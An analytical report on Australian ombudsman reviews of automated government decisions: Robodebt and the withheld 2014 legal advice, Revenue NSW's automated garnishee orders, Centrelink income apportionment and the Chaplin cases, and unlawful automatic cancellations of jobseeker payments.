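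Hurman relented, but asked for a paragraph explaining why the two advices "appear different but don't contradict each other", which Pulford supplied. Hurman's draft reply on the morning of 23 February included both advices. By mid-afternoon, Wilson had received a version with only the 2017 advice attached, and she replied, "Thanks – fine to go." The Royal Commission was satisfied that Wilson decided to withhold the 2014 advice. Wilson said she couldn't remember who had decided, and that it might have been her or Halbert.

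Pulford had also pointed out that the Ombudsman had so far made only an informal request, and could issue a formal notice that would leave few grounds for refusing. The Royal Commission noticed the same weakness, and a committee of the Parliament of Australia later quoted its explanation that the Ombudsman Act contained no penalty for ignoring a request. Failing to comply with a formal demand was an offence.

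### The explanation of 1 March

The investigators found out about the earlier objection anyway, because Human Services had given them the 2015 ministerial brief on 20 January. On 24 February Macleod quoted the brief's sentence about legislative change and asked Social Services for the advice behind it.

Halbert now wanted a document that explained why her department had changed its position, and nobody could find one. McBride had told her he didn't remember. Murray Kimber, who had worked on the proposal in 2015, had written an account in January, mostly from memory because he had thrown away his notebooks. He recalled Human Services presenting a revised scheme that would not change how it calculated overpayments.

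In his first draft, Hurman was fairly candid about the gap, writing that it was "unclear" whether Social Services had misunderstood the proposal in 2014 or Human Services had amended it afterwards. Halbert replied that both things had happened. A colleague then redrafted the passage to say that Human Services "took DSS' concerns into account and made adjustments to the process", and added that Social Services was satisfied the scheme met legislative requirements. Wilson asked only for "smoothing" to be changed to "apportioning", and the reply went to Macleod on the afternoon of 1 March.

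Social Services replied that the lawyers in 2014 had been considering a different proposal. It wrote that, as the scheme now operated, the department averaged income only when it had no other information and had tried to get some from the recipient. The Royal Commission called the statement about adjustments "plainly false". Social Services did not send the instructions for the 2014 advice, which would have shown that the lawyers had been asked about essentially the scheme that Human Services later built.

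### How the legal question left the report

Macleod had sent Human Services an outline of the report on 30 January, and a manager there saw "a great opportunity to effectively co-write the report". He wrote that the investigators were short of time, so they could copy and paste any wording the department suggested. Jonathan Hutson, a senior colleague, wanted to "take out problem areas", particularly "the sections on accuracy and fairness". He also warned against words like "improve" and "clarify" because they implied that something was wrong with the system. Golightly complained that the outline went beyond the Ombudsman's remit. She and her colleagues worked on their response into the early hours of 3 February, before a meeting with the investigators that day.

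The Ombudsman Act requires the office to hear from an agency before criticising it. Iain Anderson, who became Ombudsman in 2022, told the Royal Commission in a written statement that the office still sends agencies preliminary drafts and accepts tracked changes (Anderson 2023). He found the departments unusually persistent in pushing their own position on Robodebt. He also thought their reading of the document requests was "somewhat strained", and noted that they had sometimes answered with pasted extracts or summaries of legal advice instead of the documents.

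On 10 March Macleod sent the draft report to Finn Pratt, the secretary of Social Services, for comment. Pratt replied that the scheme was operating in line with legislative requirements. He had not seen the 2014 advice and did not check the statement before signing it. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the Ombudsman placed substantial weight on this assurance and published the letter as an appendix. Both departments then cited the Ombudsman's report, including Pratt's statement, as evidence that Robodebt was lawful, which meant that Social Services was relying on its own assurance.

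On 24 March, however, a Human Services lawyer found no error of law in Carney's decision and recommended that the department accept it. Other tribunal members were also setting aside debts during these weeks. One official worried that leaving one of these decisions unchallenged would "open up Pandora's box".

The Canberra Times reported Macleod's evidence that her team had concerns about averaging, but that she could not persuade Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, to include them in the final report. The decision was Glenn's because the Act does not allow an Ombudsman to delegate a report of this kind. Human Services clearly wanted a milder report, but the February emails contain criticism of the passages on accuracy and fairness. They do not show that the department got the text on legality removed.

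Glenn told the Royal Commission that he had doubted the department's legal advice even without seeing the withheld documents. He conceded that he should have referred the matter to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, according to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023). He could also have hired outside counsel, advised the department to hire its own, or issued a formal notice for the remaining documents. Even without taking any of these steps, he could have kept the doubts in the report and explained that no independent party had resolved them.

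### The consultants' review

On 31 January 2017, eight days after Musolino recommended an outside legal review, Campbell contacted a partner at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). Human Services, which had just decided not to seek outside legal advice, engaged PwC from February to help with what the National Anti-Corruption Commission describes as "operational issues". A consultant with that brief tries to make a system run better and does not examine whether it is lawful.

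PwC had nearly finished its report by early June. The Royal Commission found that Campbell decided the firm should not finalise or deliver it, because its account of the scheme's deficiencies would damage the department's reputation and her own. The department still paid the rest of the fee. When it referred her for investigation, the Royal Commission also alleged that she wanted to keep the scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman, who had already published a report by then.

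The evidence about who stopped the report is weaker than that account suggests. When the National Anti-Corruption Commission asked PwC for records of any instruction not to finish the report, PwC produced eight documents, none of which recorded such an instruction. The Commission concluded that Campbell had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

Even a finished report would probably have left the main legal question open, though a detailed account of the scheme's faults might have led more people to ask it. An agency may be able to withhold the results of an assurance review it commissions. An ombudsman's report is much harder to suppress, so what Glenn put in his mattered more.

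### The findings of 2023 and 2026

The Royal Commission said the departments had deceived the Ombudsman's office and thwarted one of the best chances to end the scheme. The Canberra Times reported that it also found that doubts about the scheme's lawfulness should have been obvious to Glenn. He had failed to "confront a fundamental issue in the investigation" by neither getting outside legal advice nor recommending that the department get it.

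The Robodebt Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate. An inspector then found that the NACC's head had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an independent reviewer reopened the matter in February 2025. After 35 days of private hearings, the NACC reported in March 2026 that Withnell had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by misleading Social Services officers in 2015, and Wilson by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four, Halbert, Musolino, Campbell and Morrison.

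The Commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution. Some of their key admissions and statements were inadmissible in criminal proceedings, and the remaining evidence could not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. The Commission made its findings against them on the balance of probabilities, the lower civil standard, which it applies more strictly to allegations this serious.

The Royal Commission found that Halbert, like Wilson, knew the explanation of 1 March was false. The later decision to clear her suggests that not everyone involved meant to deceive. Halbert had taken over the subject in December 2016 and relied on what Kimber remembered. When she approved the substance of Hurman's draft, she wrote to him, "I agree that this is the answer (it is true)." An official who believes a false explanation can mislead a reviewer as effectively as one who is lying. The reviewer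 may be unable to tell the two apart, and in either case the safeguard is to check the explanation.

### Deception, or a question left undecided

The evidence that officials misled the Ombudsman is strong. Dated emails show that Social Services lawyers identified the 2014 advice as relevant and that the department then sent a reply without it. The false explanation also did damage by giving Glenn a reason to think the conflict between the two advices was settled. In March 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2023) said that the withheld material had hampered the office's ability to decide whether Robodebt was lawful. After being shown 2014 emails that were new to her, Macleod testified that the office would have publicly called for action on the scheme if it had seen them. She was speaking with hindsight, but she had argued at the time for including the legal concerns, and the emails would have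 strengthened her case with Glenn.

Deception explains less about the last six weeks before publication. By the evening of 1 March the office had the 2014 advice, the 2017 advice and the brief that mentioned legislative change. It could see that lawyers in the same department had apparently reached opposite conclusions, the second after the investigation had begun, and that its request for notes and emails had produced a single combined document.

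Social Services claimed that averaging was a last resort, used after attempts to get information from the recipient. The investigators could have tested this claim against their own findings. Glenn knew that Human Services had stopped asking employers for payroll records, so averaging now followed some unanswered letters. Most people in the 2015 pilot had not answered.

The legal question did not depend on what the departments had thought in 2014, and an outside opinion would not have taken long. Social Services instructed the law firm Clayton Utz in July 2018 and had a draft in under five weeks. Officials recognised that it raised serious issues for the scheme but left it in draft for more than a year. In 2019 the Australian Government Solicitor took less than three weeks to advise, also in draft, that a recipient challenging her averaged debt had good prospects of winning.

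Failure to decide therefore better explains the published report's silence, although the report might well have been different if the departments had been honest. Glenn's concession about the tribunal supports this, because he said he had doubts at the time. AUSPUBLAW's *Beyond 'quiet criticism'* (2023) similarly argues that the office's passive approach left recipients dependent on the courts when the office could have used its own-motion powers instead. In Glenn's favour, the investigation was quick and under pressure. Anderson wrote that an own-motion investigation might take 12 months, and thought this one very short for such a major issue. But the hurry was another reason to publish the doubts as unresolved.

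The same thing happened two years later. In February 2019 Michael Manthorpe, by then the Ombudsman, sent Human Services a draft of his follow-up report that included a part on legality. Renée Leon, Campbell's successor, replied on 8 March that the legal position was "not uncertain", and objected that comments on it might influence a court case about averaging. Five days later Manthorpe told her that he would remove that part. Leon received the Government Solicitor's draft advice on 27 March. She did not tell Manthorpe that her assurance had been wrong, and he published the report in April without the part on legality.

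## Two ombudsman reviews that formed their own view of the law

In December 2018, the New South Wales Ombudsman's office suggested that Revenue NSW, a state agency, get outside legal advice about its automated debt collection. This was two months before Michael Manthorpe sent Human Services his draft on Robodebt. Revenue NSW decided it didn't need the advice, so the office hired barristers and later published their opinion. In 2023 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, also took a position on the law, reporting that Centrelink had for years used an unlawful method, separate from Robodebt's, to work out what people had earned while on benefits.

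### How Revenue NSW took money from bank accounts

Revenue NSW collects the state's taxes and unpaid fines. Since 1998 it has been able to issue garnishee orders, which courts traditionally made case by case. An order can require a bank to hand over money from a debtor's account, and the debtor gets no specific warning beforehand. Revenue NSW issued 6,905 garnishee orders in 2010–11 and 1,517,748 in 2017–18, according to the NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024).

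From January 2016, software selected the people to target and issued the orders. A database held the names and debts of people with overdue fines, and a second program applied business rules to it. Some rules checked legal preconditions, such as how long ago the person had received the fine. Others removed people from the list, for instance if they had died. Every night the program sent the major banks a file that typically listed thousands of debtors and the maximum amount to take from each.

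Some people found out that money had been taken from their bank accounts when they couldn't pay for groceries or buy a ticket home. Many agreed that they owed the fine but complained that they had been left with no money. The Ombudsman's office opened an investigation in March 2016 and focused on hardship. During the investigation, Revenue NSW told banks to leave at least $447.70 in each account and stopped charging debtors $65 for every repeat order.

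In September 2018 the agency also added a machine-learning model to identify vulnerable debtors so the software could exclude them. Revenue NSW reported that the model was 96% accurate when tested on 250,000 people. But the test measured the model's agreement with the agency's own assessments of who was vulnerable. If staff had been too strict about hardship, a model that matched their assessments would be too strict as well. The Ombudsman did not examine the model's design.

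None of these changes dealt with the legal problem, and complainants could hardly have raised it. Paul Miller, the Ombudsman who later reported on the automation, said "They didn't even know about it," according to Information Age.

### Whether software can be "satisfied"

Under the Fines Act 1996, the head of Revenue NSW, or a public servant acting as the head's delegate, may make a garnishee order "only if satisfied" that the Act authorises enforcement. The Act does not mention computers, but other statutes do. For example, the Parliament of Australia's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025* (2025) lets software waive small student-assistance debts and treats the software's decisions as those of the departmental secretary.

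In October 2020 two barristers, James Emmett and Myles Pulsford, advised the Ombudsman on how far Revenue NSW could go without such a provision. They thought the agency could use software as long as its use was consistent with the Act. But being satisfied is a state of mind that an official has to reach by reasoning. According to the Ombudsman's summary, quoted in iTnews' *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system*, the orders made from 2016 to March 2019 were therefore unlawful because "no authorised person engaged in a mental process of reasoning".

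This fault is different from Robodebt's. The orders would be unlawful even if everyone on the nightly file owed the fine and had ignored every notice, because Parliament gave the decision to an official and no official made it. Business rules that matched the Act's preconditions perfectly would not fix this, and an independent recalculation that confirmed every amount would not reveal it. A reviewer has to check who the Act says must decide, as well as what they must decide.

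Revenue NSW had added an official to the process in March 2019, and thought this removed any doubt and any need for legal advice. Before each file went to the banks, the software produced a single report on the whole batch, with a traffic light for each business rule. If the lights were all green, the official approved the batch. But the software had already applied the same rules when it chose the names, so the lights were almost always green. A red light usually meant a coding error or an inconsistency between the two sets of rules. The official was in effect checking that the batch conformed to the rules, and Emmett and Pulsford advised that the new step did not fully cure the problem.

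Revenue NSW received their opinion in November 2020, while the system was suspended because of the pandemic. It added some statements about the Act to the batch report and restarted the system for all fines in June 2021. The Ombudsman had no power to stop it. That November he published the opinion with *The new machinery of government* (2021), a report to the state parliament on automated decisions. The agency's chief executive pointed out in *Statement from Revenue CEO Scott Johnston* that people receive at least three notices over 90 days before the agency considers an order. Those notices are relevant to fairness, but they don't establish who made the decision.

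### The second opinion, and the 2024 findings

Publication prompted Revenue NSW to consult the Crown Solicitor's Office, the state government's lawyers. On their advice, it rewrote the batch report in early 2022 to explain what each light meant, and required the official to tick a box confirming that they were satisfied. Emmett and another barrister, Erin O'Connor Jardine, reviewed the new version and advised in May 2023 that it still did not comply. They thought a ticked box didn't show that the official understood the limits of the information or had considered the alternatives.

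Miller opened a new investigation in June 2023. Revenue NSW suspended the system again and asked the state's Solicitor General, Michael Sexton, for advice. In August, he and a fellow barrister, Zelie Heger, advised that the current version was lawful.

The two sets of lawyers agreed that an official had to engage in real reasoning, and that merely accepting the software's result was not enough. They also agreed that an official could decide many cases in one batch, though Sexton and Heger warned that a court might find it "artificial" to suppose that anyone could think about thousands of debtors at once. They disagreed about what the official had to think about:

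- Under section 71, enforcement action "is to be taken" once the preconditions are met. Sexton and Heger read this as an order. Emmett had first assumed the same, but after a 2021 court decision on similar words he preferred, with "real doubt", to read it as an expectation that the official could depart from.
- The agency can also seize property or place a charge on land. Emmett thought the official had to consider those options before choosing a garnishee order, and Sexton and Heger did not.
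- Emmett thought an official who didn't open the individual files needed a reasonable basis for believing that nothing in them would matter. Sexton and Heger found no such requirement in the Act.

Miller adopted the Solicitor General's view wherever the opinions conflicted. He reasoned that the arguments were finely balanced and only a court could settle them, that an agency could reasonably rely on its state's Solicitor General, and that Sexton had the advantage of having read Emmett's opinions. The last reason is weak, because Miller could have sent Sexton's opinion to Emmett for a reply. He had already gone back to Emmett twice, first about the 2021 court decision and then about the agency's changes to the system.

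However, Miller questioned the Solicitor General's reasoning. Sexton and Heger had argued that Parliament was unlikely to have wanted a detailed assessment in every case, because there would be so many cases. Miller warned that this argument would be circular if the number was high only because of the software. When Parliament passed the Act in 1996, nobody could have issued orders on anything like this scale.

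| Period | The official's part in issuing orders for fines | Advice from the Ombudsman's barristers | Miller's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2016 to March 2019 | None | Unlawful | Contrary to law |
| March 2019 to March 2022 | Approved batches using traffic lights | Legal faults remained | Wrong, but not shown to be unlawful |
| From March 2022 | Also ticked a box confirming satisfaction | Unlawful | No adverse finding |

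In its submissions about the middle period, Revenue NSW argued that a poor form does not make a decision unlawful if the official did the necessary thinking, and that its officials were senior and trained enough to have done it. Miller accepted that this was possible. He had no direct evidence against it, such as testimony from the officials, so he found only that the system had given them no clear and complete basis for their decisions and had not recorded those decisions properly. Interviewing a few officials, or checking how long they spent on each batch, would have tested the agency's claim.

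Miller also found that the agency had acted unlawfully when it used the fully automated system for other state debts, such as ambulance fees, from March 2018 to March 2019. He did not recommend refunds. He thought a legal challenge unlikely because a debtor who persuaded a court to reverse an order would still owe the fine. That is a good reason for an ombudsman to take up the question rather than leave it to the courts.

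The NSW Government said that Revenue NSW would carry out all the recommendations. It blamed the earlier faults on its predecessor and said there was "no suggestion" that the current use of the system was unlawful. But Emmett and O'Connor Jardine had said the year before that it was unlawful, and Miller had published their opinion in full alongside the Solicitor General's. Miller's finding left the agency free to restart the system, but readers of his report could see that good lawyers disagreed about whether its use was lawful.

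### Income apportionment and how it differs from Robodebt

Before 7 December 2020, Centrelink had to count a person's pay in the benefit fortnight in which they earned it. Employers' pay periods often straddled two benefit fortnights, and payslips didn't always show which days the person had worked. When Centrelink reviewed such a case, it spread the pay evenly over the pay period and counted part of it in each benefit fortnight, a method called income apportionment.

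For example, take a single man on Newstart Allowance at the 2014–15 rates, when the full benefit was about $520 a fortnight. He earns $1,600 in one week of work. The payslip covers two weeks, one in each of two benefit fortnights. Because he did all the work in the first, the law takes away that fortnight's $520 and leaves the next payment alone. Apportionment counts $800 in each fortnight and cuts each payment by $405, or $810 altogether. Centrelink then asks him to repay $290 that he doesn't owe. (If he had earned $700, apportionment would have favoured him by $75.)

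Robodebt spread a whole year's income from tax data, so it could produce the false debt of $6,760 in the earlier example. Apportionment started from real payslips and usually moved income by only a fortnight or so, but Centrelink used it for much longer than Robodebt. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Resolution Approach for Income Apportionment* (2025) estimates that it may have affected 5.5 million debts, owed by about 3 million people and worth $4.4 billion. The $4.4 billion is the total value of those debts, not the amount of error in them.

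Many people who disputed a Robodebt by sending in payslips probably had their debts recalculated by apportionment, according to the Parliamentary Library's *Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Bill 2025* (2025), a briefing for members of parliament. Even some of the reduced debts in Glenn's case studies may have been wrong.

### The Commonwealth Ombudsman's two reports of 2023

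A senator questioned the practice in October 2020, and a few months later the tribunal sent two debts back to Services Australia for recalculation. The agency paused many reviews while it took legal advice. Anderson's office was investigating complaints about the delays, but Services Australia did not tell it about the underlying legal problem until early 2023 (Anderson, 2023, *Lessons in lawfulness*).

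In March 2023 he opened an own-motion investigation and used section 9 of the Ombudsman Act to compel the departments to answer and to hand over their legal advice, which his office had requested only informally in 2017. By July he had concluded that Services Australia and its predecessor had been apportioning income unlawfully since at least 2003. But his position was much easier than Glenn's, because the departments accepted that the method was unlawful.

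The departments' lawyers disagreed about how to recalculate the debts, especially where a payslip didn't show the days worked. Anderson recommended that the departments either get an opinion from the Commonwealth Solicitor-General or have the tribunal refer the question to the Federal Court, rather than choosing between the lawyers' views himself. The Solicitor-General suggested that the lawyers first try to agree. Anderson published only a summary of his report to keep the legal advice confidential, so outsiders could not compare the arguments as they could in the Revenue NSW case.

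He also objected to the departments' instructions to staff to recalculate a past debt only if the person asked for a review. People who didn't know about the error were unlikely to ask. The law let officials reopen any decision for a "sufficient reason", and Anderson thought the instructions discouraged them from using that discretion.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's second report, *Accountability in Action* (December 2023), examined how the departments were handling the roughly 100,000 cases they had identified by then. Across both reports, the departments accepted 11 recommendations in full and one in part, according to the Ombudsman's *Income apportionment* page. In the Department of Social Services' *Statement on historic income apportionment*, ministers welcomed the first report and agreed that the problem had taken too long to resolve. In the department's later *Income apportionment Full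 Court of the Federal Court decision*, they called the practice a "genuine misinterpretation of the law" and put the median affected debt at $330.

### What the courts held in Chaplin

Matthew Chaplin received youth allowance, a benefit for young people, while working casual shifts at a grocery store in 2014 and 2015. He reported his pay after tax but should have reported it before tax. In 2019 the department told him he owed $911.98, which it had calculated by apportionment, according to Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026).

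By the time Chaplin's case reached the tribunal, neither side was relying on apportionment. They disagreed about how to treat pay he had received when nobody could tell in which benefit fortnight he had earned it. The High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services* (2026) uses one week's pay as an example. Chaplin earned $473.55 between 4 and 10 August 2014, but one benefit fortnight ended midweek, on 6 August. His employer paid him on 14 August.

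| Method | Counted in the fortnight ending 6 August | Counted in the fortnight starting 7 August |
|---|---|---|
| Apportionment, by days | $202.95 | $270.60 |
| Chaplin's argument | $0 | $0 |
| The department's argument | $0 | $473.55 |

The tribunal decided that Chaplin earned each week's pay on the Sunday, when the working week ended, which was neither side's argument. Its method also put the $473.55 in the second fortnight, and over the whole year it produced a debt of $806.16, the same as the department's method.

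On 15 July 2025 all three judges of the Full Court of the Federal Court held that the tribunal was wrong, because Chaplin earned his pay on the days he worked. But two of them found that the mistake made no difference and dismissed his appeal. They accepted his argument that the provision about income "first earned, derived or received" could not assign pay to a fortnight if nobody knew when he had earned it. They relied instead on a more general instruction to work out a person's income for each fortnight, under which the pay counted when he received it. The third judge, Justice Kennett, thought the law had one correct answer that could not vary with the evidence. In his view, a decision-maker who couldn't tell when Chaplin had earned the pay couldn't be satisfied that it created a debt.

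The Department of Social Services (2025) announced that the court had accepted its preferred reading. This overstated the ruling, because the majority had reached the department's result partly by agreeing with Chaplin. On 17 June 2026, the High Court of Australia unanimously dismissed Chaplin's final appeal and adopted the department's reading of the provision. The judges read the words "is to be taken into account" as an instruction, and could not accept that Parliament wanted officials to ignore known income because a date was missing. Pay therefore counts in the earliest fortnight in which the decision-maker can be satisfied that the person had earned or received it.

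The decision covers benefit periods before 7 December 2020. The court did not rule that apportionment had been lawful, and under the court's own rule the whole payment counts in one fortnight. The decision does not justify Robodebt either, because an annual tax total does not usually show the fortnight in which someone received their pay.

Anderson was probably wise not to choose between the competing pieces of legal advice. The tribunal, the Full Court majority and the High Court each read the law differently, and he could easily have backed an interpretation the courts later rejected. He took less risk in saying that apportionment was unlawful, which nobody contested in *Chaplin*.

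### What Parliament changed

Parliament dealt with apportionment without waiting for the High Court, in the same 2025 Act that lets software waive small student debts. The Act took effect on 5 December 2025 and treats past decisions as never having been invalid merely because Centrelink apportioned the person's income. Anderson's finding was right when he made it, but a reviewer who now examines a debt from 2015 can no longer call it unlawful because of the apportionment.

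The Act has two exceptions. It does not validate averaging under Robodebt. The Parliamentary Library thought it unclear whether this exception also covers Robodebt-era debts based on payslips. The Act also preserves claims that people already had under general law, meaning judge-made law.

For new calculations of pay from before December 2020, officials must now use the first of these methods that the evidence allows:

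1. Count the pay in the benefit fortnight in which the person earned it.
2. If they can't identify that fortnight but know the pay period, apportion the pay.
3. If they know neither, count it in the fortnight in which the person received it.

A weekly payslip shows the pay period, so someone in Chaplin's position would now have their income apportioned. The High Court announced its answer six months after the Act took effect. That answer matches the third method and applies to new calculations only when the first two methods fail.

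The government argued that recalculating potentially millions of old debts would cost billions of dollars and distress the people involved, and that most debts would hardly change. It cited a sample of 970 debts involving earnings, of which 614 relied on apportionment. Services Australia could recalculate 410 of those, and it reduced 264 by a median of $99 and increased 119 by a median of $67. But only about 5% of the recalculations used evidence of the exact days worked, and most counted pay when the person received it. The results therefore mostly compare one approximation with another, and do not show how far the debts were from what people really owed.

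The department's impact analysis also argued that apportionment was reasonable because it "went largely unnoticed and unchallenged for decades". This is a poor argument, since people can't challenge a calculation they don't know about. Anglicare Australia, a network of charities, opposed the validation because it denied people proper consideration of their cases.

In return, the Act set up a scheme offering one-off payments to people with affected debts from September 2003. According to the Parliamentary Library, the minister proposed repaying debts under $200 in full and paying between $200 and $600 for each other debt. Someone with five debts of $300 would receive $1,000, and someone with a single debt of $15,000 would receive $600. Anyone who accepts a payment gives up their claims against the Commonwealth over apportionment. After the High Court's decision, the Department of Social Services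 (2026) confirmed the $600 maximum and directed people to the scheme.

Money does little to remedy a criminal conviction. The government contacted 159 people whose prosecutions between 2018 and 2023 had been affected by apportionment. In November 2023, two people convicted in affected cases were still serving custodial sentences. Prosecutors had withdrawn all the active cases by December 2023. In 2025 the Ombudsman told a Senate committee he was concerned that the bill did not address wrongful prosecutions.

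## Jobseeker payment cancellations: two reviews of one system

In February 2025 Iain Anderson announced another own-motion investigation, this time into whether the government had been cancelling unemployed people's benefits lawfully. Parliament had changed the law in 2022 so that officials could choose not to cancel a payment, but the software kept cancelling payments automatically. The consultancy Deloitte was already reviewing the same system for the employment department. Anderson compared the cancellations with the statute, while Deloitte examined the department's policy, business rules and software and gave no legal advice.

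### Demerits, penalties and who imposes them

Unemployed Australians usually have to do tasks such as attending appointments and applying for jobs in return for their benefit. The government calls these tasks mutual obligations. Since July 2018 it has enforced them through the Targeted Compliance Framework, a system of demerits and penalties that runs largely on software.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) is responsible for the framework. Services Australia pays the benefits and decides on the heavier penalties. Most jobseekers also have an employment services provider, an outside organisation that the government contracts to help people find work. The provider sets their tasks and reports failures. (About 29% of jobseekers used an online service instead in May 2025.)

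The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) sets out the steps that lead to a cancellation:

1. A jobseeker who misses a task without a valid reason gets a demerit and moves from the Green Zone to the Warning Zone.
2. After three demerits, the provider interviews the person to check that the tasks are suitable. After five, Services Australia makes its own assessment. Anyone who turns out not to be capable of the tasks goes back to the Green Zone.
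3. Everyone else enters the Penalty Zone, where Services Australia investigates each further failure. Without a reasonable excuse, a person loses one week's payment for the first failure and two weeks' for the second.
4. On the third failure the person loses the payment altogether, and has to wait four weeks and apply again.

JobSeeker, the main unemployment payment, started at $715.10 a fortnight when Anderson reported. A cancellation therefore cost a recipient at least $1,430. Anderson noted that recipients were already below the poverty line.

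### From "must" to "may"

Until April 2022, section 42AF(2) of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 required Services Australia to penalise a persistent failure if the person had no reasonable excuse. The penalty for a third failure was cancellation. The process was consistent with this law. An official considered the excuse and, if it wasn't good enough, recorded the failure in the computer system, which immediately cancelled the payment.

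On 8 April 2022 an amending Act changed "must" to "may". An official who rejected an excuse now had to consider whether cancellation was the right response in the jobseeker's circumstances. The government's explanatory memorandum to the bill gave the example of a jobseeker who misses a morning appointment but attends later the same day.

Suppose a man in the Penalty Zone forgets a morning appointment, his third failure there, and turns up that afternoon. The official decides that forgetting is not a reasonable excuse. Under the law in force until 7 April, he loses his payment, and the software cancels it lawfully. Under the law in force from 8 April, the official could decide that a few hours' lateness doesn't justify four weeks without income. The same software now acts unlawfully, because it cancels the payment as soon as she records the failure, before she can make that decision.

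At Revenue NSW, the Fines Act gave the decision to an official and did not mention computers. Here, section 6A of the Act lets DEWR's secretary use software to make decisions and treats those decisions as the secretary's own. However, an official or the software must still weigh the person's circumstances. Anderson found that the software didn't allow for this and that officials weren't doing it either.

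### Why nobody changed the software

DEWR told Anderson that it had meant the amendment "to better reflect existing practice and procedures". The amendment was meant to support Services Australia's practice of sometimes accepting an excuse soon after a cancellation and reinstating the payment immediately. DEWR therefore planned no changes to its processes, and the explanatory memorandum reflected this. But the memorandum also described a power not to cancel whenever a penalty was "not the appropriate response". Anderson answered that Parliament had enacted a broad discretion, whatever the officials had intended.

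Within DEWR, the policy staff assumed that the lawyers knew the software cancelled payments automatically. The lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. They told Anderson that they had never designed the amendment to support automated decisions.

Services Australia nearly caught the problem. On 23 April 2021 it asked DEWR for more detail about the removal of "must" and said it was "critically important" to discuss this and its other questions. The two agencies met four days later. DEWR then wrote that the bill would support existing processes, not change them, and that it understood Services Australia had identified no impacts. Services Australia raised nothing further, and it could not show Anderson any record of its own analysis. The government introduced the bill a month after the meeting.

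DEWR's later routine tests could not reveal the error. Before each software release, its staff checked that the code followed the business rules, and nobody had changed the rules on cancellation. Services Australia had a quality-checking system to find decisions that the legislation didn't support, but Anderson thought it would probably have missed the error too, because the agency assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful.

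### Who raised the alarm

Outside lawyers told DEWR about the problem in September 2023, while advising it on something else. DEWR took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It paused the cancellations on 4 July 2024 but did not announce the pause. Anderson accepted that the position might have been unclear in September, but thought DEWR should have acted on the March draft without delay. He wrote that, by waiting, DEWR had apparently chosen to pass the risk to jobseekers.

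Welfare groups had given general warnings about the framework for much longer. The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS, 2025) has opposed it since 2018, and other groups told a parliamentary inquiry into the 2022 bill about the dangers of automating these decisions. An outsider could read the amended section but would have found it hard to see that an official's entry in a computer system triggered a cancellation. The earliest known warning about the amendment itself was a question in April 2021 from Services Australia, the agency that ran the process.

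DEWR briefed the Ombudsman's office on 27 November 2024, and ACOSS complained to the office on 6 December. ACOSS says the investigation was a response to its complaint, while Anderson mentions both the briefing and the complaint in his report. He thought DEWR should have told his office in July, when the department paused the cancellations.

### The August 2025 finding

Anderson reviewed the cancellations against section 42AF(2) as amended. In August 2025 he reported that both agencies had acted contrary to law in cancelling the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024.

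He could reach this conclusion without inspecting the code. He asked the agencies what they had changed when the law changed, and they said only one legal instrument. His position was also fairly secure, since DEWR had paused the cancellations based on its own legal advice and neither agency contested the finding.

A further 45 people lost their payments under another provision, section 42AM, which covers people who don't reconnect with employment services within four weeks of being told to. In September 2024 DEWR discovered that the software was counting the four weeks from the wrong notice. For example, someone who learned of a failure on 1 March and of the requirement to reconnect on 3 March should have had until 31 March, but the software cancelled the payment on 29 March. DEWR paused these cancellations on 24 September, but its process for stopping them failed in 45 cases.

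Anderson also found that DEWR had never put in place a safeguard required by the 2022 Act, the Digital Protections Framework. Section 159A required DEWR's secretary to make this set of binding rules for digital employment services, covering matters such as fair procedure, human rights, bias and privacy. DEWR drafted the framework in 2022 and 2023 but postponed it after the Robodebt Royal Commission, to keep it consistent with the government's wider work on automated decisions. Although the section set no deadline, Anderson replied that the secretary could have made the rules and revised them later, and that a delay of more than three years did not satisfy the Act.

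He thought building these protections into DEWR's processes could have reduced the risk of the error. That is plausible, but DEWR believed it already had most of them, including quality assurance. Requiring quality assurance would have helped only if somebody had checked the software against the amended section.

Anderson made seven recommendations, and the agencies accepted them all. He asked DEWR not to resume cancellations under section 42AF(2) until it could ensure they were lawful, and to make the Digital Protections Framework. He also asked the agencies to:

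- give staff a short guide to who does what when the government drafts legislation, including who checks the software
- train decision-makers every year in administrative law
- set up continuing checks that the framework complies with the law
- plan how to find errors and compensate people, in bulk where possible
- fix errors quickly and tell the Ombudsman about them promptly.

The guide and the training depend on staff remembering to ask the right question. The recommendation on continuing checks is stronger, but it does not specifically require DEWR to link each encoded rule to a section of the Act.

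### What Deloitte was asked to check

Deloitte reviewed the system from December 2024 to June 2025, examining it "against operational policy, business rules and IT", according to DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) page. Taken literally, that describes a conformity check, which all the unlawful cancellations under section 42AF(2) would have passed.

The agreed scope was somewhat wider. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), dated 18 June, lists the questions the firm had to answer. One was whether the policy, business rules and software delivered the framework "consistently with relevant social security law and government policy". Others concerned urgent risks, the system's performance and DEWR's governance.

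The statement also had important limitations:

- DEWR had not engaged Deloitte to give legal advice or interpret the law.
- Deloitte had not independently verified the information DEWR gave it, unless the report said otherwise.
- Despite the word "assurance" in the title, the work was advisory and did not follow Australia's auditing and assurance standards, so Deloitte gave no formal opinion under them.

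It is hard to judge whether business rules are consistent with the law without interpreting the law. Deloitte dealt with this by describing where the system conflicted with the statute and declining to say whether any particular decision was invalid.

### Traceability and unstable code

Deloitte found that the system was not traceable because no documentation linked the statute, the department's policy, its business rules and the software's logic. The written rules also mixed conditions for penalising people with instructions for keeping the software running, which made the rules harder to compare with the law.

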